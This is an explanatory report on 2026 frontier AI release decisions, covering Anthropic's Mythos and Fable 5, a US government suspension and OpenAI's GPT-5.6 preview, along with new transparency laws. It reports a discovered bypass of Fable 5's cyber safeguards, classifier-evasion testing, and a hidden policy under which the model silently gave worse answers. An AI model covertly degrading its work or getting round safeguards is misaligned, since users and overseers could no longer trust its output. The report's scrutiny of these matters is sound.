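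Anthropic was less specific about wider access. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available, but hoped eventually to let all its users work with "Mythos-class models". It first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and planned to try them on a less risky Claude Opus model. By May, it was exempting vetted security professionals from some of the safeguards on its public models. It set no date for releasing Mythos-class models to all users and no standard that the safeguards had to meet first.

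### "Too dangerous to release"

Coverage of Mythos soon repeated the phrase from the GPT-2 headlines. The technology site The Decoder asked whether the model was "really too dangerous to release". In June, Goldman (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had initially deemed such models too dangerous to release.

Anthropic did not use the phrase in its launch post, but it was a fairer summary than in 2019, when OpenAI said it was unsure about its own decision. Anthropic was much firmer. In its first report on the programme, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026) and published on May 22, it said it had not released such a model because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse that could cause severe harm.

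"Too dangerous to release without better safeguards" would have been accurate. The qualifier matters because Anthropic could improve the safeguards, and nine weeks after the announcement it said it had done so.

### A decision that no rule required

Anthropic also published a long system card for Mythos Preview, its first for a model it was not putting on general sale. The card describes an earlier gate, on use by Anthropic's own staff. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable. For the first time, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) before widespread internal use. It wanted assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on February 24.

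One day is a short time to examine such a model. Anthropic found some problems in its safety processes only after staff had started using the model. It also admitted that it had risked underestimating the model's abilities because of oversights it discovered late.

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic assessed four kinds of catastrophic risk and concluded that they remained low:

- It judged the risk from known chemical and biological weapons very low but not negligible.
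- It judged the risk from novel weapons of these kinds low, with substantial uncertainty, even if it released the model to everyone.
- The risk from the model acting against its developers' intentions was very low, but higher than for earlier models.
- The model did not cross the threshold for automated AI research, though Anthropic was less confident of this than for any earlier model.

Cyberattacks are not on this list. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy would have allowed Anthropic to put Mythos Preview on sale in April.

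Anthropic therefore restricted the model at its own discretion, based on what the model could do, rather than under a rule set beforehand. Discretion has an advantage here, because a rule covers only the dangers that its writers thought to include. SaferAI's assessment of 12 frameworks had found that most companies did little to look for other dangers.

But Anthropic's policy did not require it to withhold the model, so outsiders can't hold the company to that decision. Anthropic could have made the model generally available the next day without breaking the policy, and another company with the same policy and test results could have released the model at once. The decision is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders were willing to give up sales in April 2026, but weaker evidence that the policy would restrain them or their successors if they wanted to release a model.

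Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher concerned with safety, did not think that withholding the model was the careful choice. He urged Anthropic to release it, arguing that a developer learns much more about a model from general use. He suggested that Anthropic could make the model refuse too many cybersecurity requests at first, or send risky ones to a weaker model.

### A warning that is also an advertisement

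Other critics doubted Anthropic's motives. A company that wants to buy an AI programmer could read Anthropic's warning about AI hacking as a sales pitch. In the launch post, Anthropic wrote that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It attributed the new model's hacking ability to its general skill in coding and reasoning, and reported that it had the highest scores of any model on a range of coding tests.

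Researchers had made the same complaint about GPT-2 in 2019, and in both cases the developer had reason to impress investors. As Goldman noted, Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock market listing around the start of June, just over a week before it released a public model of the same class.

The wording can't settle the motive, because the same sentence can be both a sincere warning and a good advertisement. What Anthropic gave up and gained is more helpful evidence. It gave up nine weeks of public sales of its best model, which is a real sacrifice. The $100 million in credits is less impressive than it sounds, because credits cost a company only the computing they use, and the partners included some of the world's largest technology firms. Anthropic gained publicity, close working relationships with the partners, and discussions with the US government.

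Some people also suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve the model to everyone and was presenting a shortage as caution. The evidence is circumstantial. Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much per token as the model that Anthropic released to the public in June, and the company then rationed that cheaper model among subscribers because of limited capacity. But a shortage does not explain why Anthropic allowed its partners to use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity. If capacity had been the only problem, Anthropic could have charged a high price and let customers use the model for anything.

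### Whether the danger was real

Anthropic's warning could have been correct even if the company wanted attention. The most independent early test came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks and called the model "a step up" in a field where AI was already improving rapidly. According to Anthropic's May report, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks from beginning to end.

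Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that security professionals were also worried, and gave one reason that Anthropic's researchers had explained in a video. Existing models could find serious flaws one at a time, but Mythos might find five in the same program and combine them into a new and more dangerous attack.

Some of the strongest praise came from Anthropic's partners, who had used the model but also had a relationship with the company. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

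Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) described a calmer mood among security specialists by May 20, with some considering the broader response overblown. Officials in several countries had met banks to assess the risk, and the White House was considering rules for releasing new models. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose own explainer had drawn complaints of alarmism, put the odds at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

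Anthropic had kept the model away from most potential attackers, so the lack of a wave of attacks did not show that it was harmless. Sceptics had a better argument in GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that matched Mythos Preview on a range of security tests and whose launch had not led to a catastrophe.

On June 11, the research group Epoch AI examined this argument in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of all the public evidence it could find. The review separates two skills that most attacks need and that the debate had often mixed together. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software. Exploit development means working out how to use a known weakness, for example to run an attacker's code on somebody else's machine.

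For exploit development, Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models had looked equal partly because some testers used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one partners received. Many of the tests were also too easy to show a difference, since both models scored close to the maximum.

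The evidence on discovery was less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase may reflect a much better model, but Project Glasswing also paid for a great deal of extra searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security company AISLE claimed that some small, freely downloadable models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

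Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, was a harder test because its maintainers had already checked its code with several AI tools. They confirmed one minor vulnerability reported by Mythos Preview and dismissed four other reports as false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was more advanced at finding problems than earlier tools.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploit development, and that its hacking ability was not just "hype". In finding vulnerabilities, Epoch thought the main benefits were probably fewer false alarms and better identification of the flaws that mattered most.

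The outside evidence supports Anthropic's decision to limit the release better than it supports the publicity. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a post by researchers working with Anthropic, named exploit development as one of the main reasons for the limited release, and the outside evidence is strongest on that point. But the most memorable claim in April was that the model had found thousands of flaws, and that number may be due as much to the scale of the search as to the model.

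### How much a head start is worth

Project Glasswing is based on the assumption that defenders benefit from having a strong model before attackers do. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, July 2026) tests that assumption with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do. In the game, an AI developer decides how long defenders can use a new model before everyone else gets it. A defender and an attacker then race over the same software flaws in weekly rounds.

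The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it to the flaw. Each player attempts one step a week. Shipping a patch always succeeds, but the chance of success at each of the other steps depends on the player's AI model.

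If a step succeeds with probability *p* each week, it takes 1/*p* weeks on average. Landolt and colleagues estimate that an attacker with Mythos Preview has a 31% chance each week of finding a flaw and a 26% chance of turning it into an exploit. The average time to a working exploit is therefore

1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks

A defender with the same model has a 31% chance of finding the flaw, a 31% chance of writing the patch and a 37% chance of testing it successfully, and then needs a week to ship it:

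1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks

Repeating the calculation with the estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, shows why the order of access matters. These averages exclude attackers who work backwards from a patch.

| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
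| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When both the attacker and the defender move to the better model, both get faster, but the attacker's lead grows from about one and a half weeks to three. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, in which both sides run faster and the defender ends up no safer. When only the defender moves to the better model, the defender wins on average. This benefit comes from having a better model than the attacker, so withholding the model from everyone doesn't help either.

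A longer head start protects more people, but the developer loses money while it waits. The game represents the developer's payoff as

*U* = *u* − *cW*

where *u* is how well the defender does, *c* is the cost of each week's delay and *W* is the number of weeks for which only the defender has the model. The best choice is the *W* that makes *U* largest.

For Mythos Preview, the best head start in a game with two flaws was 24 weeks, which reduced the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 with an immediate public release. With only one flaw, it was about 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues then randomly varied their estimates of the models' abilities 150 times, and some head start was still the best choice in 95% of cases.

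The case for a head start is much stronger than the case for making it 168 days. The weekly probabilities are estimates that Landolt and colleagues obtained by having another AI model, GPT-5.1, play five security experts and work from published test results. The random variation reflects disagreement among these five simulated experts, who may all share GPT-5.1's mistakes. The cost of delay is also an assumption, and a higher cost would shorten the best head start. Landolt and colleagues say the game identifies a good strategy, not a precise duration.

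The game also simplifies the players. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which real defenders can't. The attacker cares only about doing damage and ignores the expense, so the game probably overstates how often real attackers would strike.

The most doubtful assumption in Anthropic's case is that attackers stay one generation behind until the developer lets them catch up. If another company sells an equally strong model in the eighth week, attackers can catch up whatever Anthropic does. In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected many companies to have such models within six to 12 months. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reported that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, no longer believed it possible to keep powerful hacking abilities out of the wrong hands.

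The game also has a single defender, whereas in April only about 50 organisations had the model and everyone else depended on them to fix shared software.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic's results suggest that slow repairs made the head start less useful than it could have been. In its May report, Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. It gave more detail on its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers.

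The model estimated that 6,202 of the flaws it had found in those projects were serious. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75.

Anthropic said the number was low partly because maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public, and because some fix flaws without announcing it. It also acknowledged that it was adding to the work of already overloaded maintainers. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

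Landolt and colleagues had found the same weak point in their game, where the speed of writing and testing patches affected the outcome more than any other ability. If a model finds flaws much faster than people can fix them, defenders end the head start with a long list of unpatched flaws. They are better off knowing about them, but their users are still exposed.

### From "yet to develop" to general release

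Between April and June, Anthropic's position on a public release changed quickly.

| Date (2026) | Who had access | Anthropic's position on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organisations | It needed to make progress on them before a general release |
| May 22 | The same group | No company had strong enough ones, but it expected a general release "in the near future" |
| June 2 | About 150 more organisations, once they met its security requirements | It had "yet to develop" the ones it needed |
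| June 9 | The public, through Claude Fable 5 | They were now strong enough |

*Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), posted on June 2, called it "a major challenge" to build safeguards that were both strong and precise. The launch post for Fable 5, published a week later, said that Anthropic had been improving them for months. Both statements can be true if the work was nearly finished on June 2 and the final tests went well. Anthropic also gave up some precision by launching Fable 5 with deliberately overcautious safeguards. Still, a reader of the June 2 post would hardly have expected a public release so soon.

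Axios pointed out how much Anthropic's position had changed since April, when the company thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. The quick change may have been justified, but without a published standard, outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had passed a fixed test or the company had lowered its requirements.

Anthropic did literally keep to its April statement, because it never put Mythos Preview on general sale. Instead, it released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Mythos 5, which had the same weights but no cybersecurity safeguards, went to the Glasswing partners as an upgrade. Both were 60% cheaper than Mythos Preview, at $10 for every million tokens a customer sent and $50 for every million the model produced.

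In April, Anthropic had controlled risk by choosing who could use the model. It let anyone use Fable 5 but restricted what they could do with it. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Barak had proposed a similar approach. Classifiers also screened for distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. To catch attacks spread over many requests, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on both models, including business customers' data, for 30 days.

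The new arrangement depends on the classifiers much more than the April one did. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, but those tests did not include attempts to evade the classifiers. One outside partner tried 30 publicly known evasion methods on single requests and got no harmful help. A patient attacker would try new methods over many requests, which is harder to test in advance.

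Anthropic again used its discretion in biology, restricting Fable 5's help with the subject even though it judged in the two models' system card that Mythos 5 fell short of the policy's threshold for novel weapons. One reason for concern was an exercise in which six biologists, each working with an expert in using AI, designed ways to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams produced better and more practical plans than every specialist team. The teams had 16 hours, and graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six teams are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that the model could replace some rare expertise.

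### The limits that users could not see

Anthropic described one more Fable 5 safeguard in the system card but not in the launch post. The safeguard limited the model's help with building the most advanced AI models, including work on training systems and specialised chip design. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced.

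For these requests, Fable 5 would give worse answers without passing the user to another model or displaying a notice. Anthropic planned to do this by changing the user's prompt, adjusting the signals inside the model or using a lightly retrained version. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

In the launch post, Anthropic wrote that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to the weaker model, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. That figure would have included any sessions that Anthropic had secretly weakened.

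A hidden limit is harder to get around, because a user who sees a refusal can keep rephrasing the request until it works. But it also leaves users unable to tell deliberate sabotage from an ordinary mistake, so they can't report false alarms, and researchers who test the model may publish wrong results. Anthropic was relying on experience after launch to make its safeguards more precise, and by hiding this one it lost much of the feedback users could have given.

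The protest began within hours. Goldman reported that it came from both longtime critics of Anthropic's secrecy and safety researchers who usually supported the company. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, feared that the policy would hold back people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

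Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Anthropic had said, as a safety reason, that it did not want to speed up developers with weaker protections. But the developers this slowed were also its competitors, and its terms of service already banned them from using Claude to build rival models. Like OpenAI's decision to sell GPT-3 through an API, the policy served both safety and business.

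On June 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and reversed its decision. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. The company told Fortune (2026) that Fable 5 would visibly switch to Opus 4.8 for these requests too, starting that week, and that developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. It recorded the change in the system card on June 11.

Anthropic made the restriction visible but did not remove it, so the change did not resolve an objection from Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai. Howard pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for advanced AI research while limiting everyone else, which would increase its lead without stopping the technology from advancing. He suggested that the leading company should instead stop using its best model for such work and let others use it. Customers had little time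 to see how the visible restriction worked, because on June 12 a US government order led Anthropic to suspend both models.

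## Summer 2026: Governments restrict access and regulate what developers say

On June 2, 2026, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5, President Donald Trump signed an executive order asking AI developers to voluntarily show the government their strongest models before release. Ten days later, the government forced Fable 5 off the market, and by the end of the month officials were approving the first customers for OpenAI's next model.

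Developers also faced new laws on what they publish. In 2026, a company could be fined for what it wrote in a launch post, and it might not have made the release decision alone.

### A voluntary review before release

In the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days. It can also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will use the model early. Trump added that this part of the order did not authorise a mandatory licence or advance permission for new models.

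Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to its other trusted partners, though news reports usually described them as coming before a public release. A company that followed the order exactly would give a model to the government first, then to the partners, and then to the public.

The administration had argued about how far to go. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had suggested vetting models the way regulators vet drugs. In May, Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier draft hours before the ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China. That draft had allowed up to 90 days of government access, according to Tech Policy Press. In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied that it was conducting any oversight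 of AI models.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a government order barring foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or on Anthropic's staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department had used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from particular countries or uses. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

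The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud computing backer, had reportedly found it. Anthropic described the method as asking Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and said the model had found a few minor ones that were already known. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a workaround. Anthropic argued that almost nobody could release a new model if the government held every company to this standard.

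Many security specialists agreed. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found that other public models, including Chinese ones, already posed the same risks. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. More than 100 security leaders made a similar case in an open letter.

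Officials blamed Anthropic for the confrontation. One told Politico anonymously that the government had used export controls only after spending hours "begging" the company to cooperate, according to the Atlantic Council. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites another Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic's statement did not mention any such requests. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, traced the government's worry to April, when Amodei "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos".

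Anthropic and Stamos judged the bypass by what it had produced, which was very little. An official could reasonably worry more about what the model could do if its safeguards failed, because Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too risky for the public without safeguards. That worry had some basis, since the UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards a broad bypass before the launch, although one narrow bypass does not prove that a broad one is close. The government published no evidence that would let outsiders decide whether the worry justified switching off the model.

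On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. He lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic did not meet these commitments.

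Anthropic announced that it had added classifiers to block more cybersecurity tasks, although it had earlier claimed that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. The classifiers may have fixed a real weakness, or Anthropic may have had to add them to get the model back. It also promised to give the government future frontier models to test before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

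Lutnick explained in a post on X, quoted by LCX, that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, Trump had disclaimed any power to require approval.

### OpenAI's two reasons for one preview

On June 26, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6, a family of three models, for about 20 customers. OpenAI gave two reasons for starting small in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026).

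Near the top of the post, OpenAI said it had shown government officials its plans and the models' abilities, and was starting with a small group "at their request." It added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer networks.

In a later passage on cybersecurity, OpenAI wrote that tests cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It said it had chosen stronger safeguards and "a phased release" because of "that uncertainty" and the jump in the model's abilities. Someone who read only this passage would think the preview was OpenAI's idea.

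Altman's post on X that day suggests that the government's request explains the preview better than OpenAI's uncertainty about the risks does. He called the preview "bad news" and said it had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI's uncertainty had evidently not been enough to make it delay general availability, though it may explain the safeguards. OpenAI also said it would use the preview to find out whether its filters blocked too much legitimate work, which is a sensible use of the delay.

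OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not require the preview either. OpenAI judged that Sol, the strongest of the three models, did not reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

OpenAI's launch post and an internal memo also differed on who had chosen the customers. In the post, OpenAI said it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which was true but left out the government's approval. In the memo, reported by The Information, Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". He was nearly as direct in public, writing that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", TechCentral reported.

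On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a broad launch. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

### The case for letting the government look first

Government agencies have knowledge that developers lack. OpenAI acknowledges in its Frontier Governance Framework that nobody outside a classified setting can fully study how a model might help with nuclear weapons. The same may be true of some cyberattacks, since a company testing its own model will not know every weakness in military networks or every method that foreign spies use.

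Early access can also help defenders directly. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued that the government needs a practical way to obtain the best American models so that it can protect systems before criminals and foreign states have similar tools. Trump's order directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, and to create a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Project Glasswing had lacked broad access and enough people to fix the flaws it found.

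Thirteen days is too short for much of that. In Landolt and colleagues' game, a defender with a model as strong as Mythos Preview needed about ten weeks on average just to ship a patch. GPT-5.6 Sol roughly matched Mythos Preview on one test of exploit development. The thirteen-day preview gave OpenAI and the government time to test safeguards, but the 20 customers could have repaired only the easiest flaws.

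Several critics of the government's methods agreed that the government should test models. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that later sued for details of the framework, wrote that frontier models should undergo rigorous testing. Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Both organizations objected to officials using unpublished standards, and Altman objected to officials choosing customers, but the government can test a model early without doing either.

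### What the public could not learn

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department already tested models before release and published some of its findings. In June, officials told it to stop publishing assessments while they carried out the executive order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models internally.

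The administration finished the voluntary framework around August 1 and briefed a few companies on August 4, but told them it would not publish the document. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that some in the industry feared uninvited companies would not volunteer for a review they knew little about.

Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from leaks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Officials urged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, not early versions. During the review, companies would have to keep the model in a high-security environment and log who used it. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release,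 which leaves a gap because nobody can recall a model once it is published.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that companies do not have to reveal a review's results or even say whether they took part. Altman chose to say that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive". Readers could not check what the government had tested or how close the model had come to failing.

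Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records, with exceptions. It sued four agencies on September 1, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). A White House spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* defended keeping even unclassified material private, saying officials had no duty to "broadcast" it.

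Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the agencies had released 132 pages of records by mid-September, which revealed the framework only "very partly". The agencies also agreed with Protect Democracy on what to produce next. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that they had declined to produce the key documents despite that agreement.

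In a letter dated October 30, the government said it was withholding all 30 remaining records, which total 60 pages. The government had to list the records, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list. The framework is seven pages long. The government said releasing the withheld material could cause "grave damage to national security". The record it cites on the legal basis for the reviews is a draft executive order from May, which it withheld as confidential advice.

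The other 28 records are messages to AI companies naming trusted partners that the government had cleared for early access to a model. The first is dated June 25, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview and more than a month before the framework was ready. The government says the names came from confidential customer lists it had received. This suggests that developers proposed customers and officials approved them, which would reconcile OpenAI's use of the word "shared" with Altman's complaint.

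### A licence in all but name

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement de facto licensing. He accepts that no single step amounts to a licence. But the government had already shown with Fable 5 that it could remove a model from the market, so OpenAI had good reason to agree when asked two weeks later to delay a launch. The government's approval in July completed the pattern of request, review and permission.

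People elsewhere on the political spectrum reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, described an involuntary system of prior approval on the day the GPT-5.6 preview began. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the result could be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything from the Biden administration.

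Under the order, the administration has no general power to stop a launch and no company has to submit a model, but this does not describe the choice OpenAI faced in June. In some ways a company is worse off than under an ordinary licensing system, where it can read the requirements, receive reasons for a refusal and appeal. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had been allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

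Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since early 2026, after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The June 12 order was not necessarily retaliation, and the reported bypass was a separate reason for it. But without published criteria, neither Anthropic nor the government could show whether the company had been treated differently from its competitors.

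The Atlantic Council article proposes rules that would make such claims easier to check. The Commerce Department would publish which abilities trigger a review and what severity justifies an emergency order. Before suspending a widely used model, the government would have to make a written finding of broad, continuing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

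### What the law requires developers to publish

States and the European Union were requiring developers to publish their standards, while the federal government kept its own secret. Most requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, apply to companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended in 2026, largely follows California's law. Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with its AI Act.

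| Rules | What large developers must publish | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model no later than its release | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar documents | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risks | The AI Act's duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission could impose fines from August 2026 |

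Under SB 53, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. If it makes a significant change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Its report on a new model must include a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which appeared three weeks after the model, would probably have been late under the law, however Google labelled the release. The law makes an exception when a developer shares a model mainly for development or evaluation, which could cover some previews.

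SB 53 also forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for these companies, but they could lose much more if customers and investors left after a court found that they had misled the public about catastrophic risk.

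Under the law, the company writes its own framework, and the state can penalise it for departing from that framework or misrepresenting what it did. The law does not set a level of safety that a model must reach. The European code goes further by requiring developers to decide which risks are acceptable, but developers send the full reports to the Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

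### A framework written for regulators

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, to meet these rules. OpenAI uses it, alongside the older Preparedness Framework, as its official framework in California and as the public summary of its safety framework in Europe.

The law changed some of the contents. OpenAI set a far lower threshold for severe harm than in the Preparedness Framework, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. California's definition of catastrophic risk is similar but also counts serious injuries. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion under the Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the European code covers harmful manipulation, so OpenAI addressed the subject again. It called its approach to manipulation exploratory, defined no danger levels, and said monitoring after release might work better than testing beforehand.

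OpenAI describes three tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The upper two tiers for biological and chemical weapons closely match the High and Critical thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could invalidate that judgement. This record would be very useful to outsiders if they could read it.

Elsewhere, the document's wording is cautious. OpenAI "may" seek advice from outside experts, takes "appropriate" safety measures, and does not deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, which the document does not quantify. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the document.

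Promises that appear only in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may also be harder to enforce. If the Frontier Governance Framework is the official one in California, the law requires OpenAI to follow that document, but OpenAI still can't mislead people about whether it keeps promises made elsewhere. Anthropic similarly published a California compliance framework in December 2025, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

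### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made the first prominent allegation under SB 53, claiming that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework required. These safeguards were meant to protect against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, rather than against malicious users.

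OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that was High in cybersecurity and could also act on its own over long periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act on its own for that long. Critics replied that the text was clear and that OpenAI should have changed it before the release if it meant something else. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

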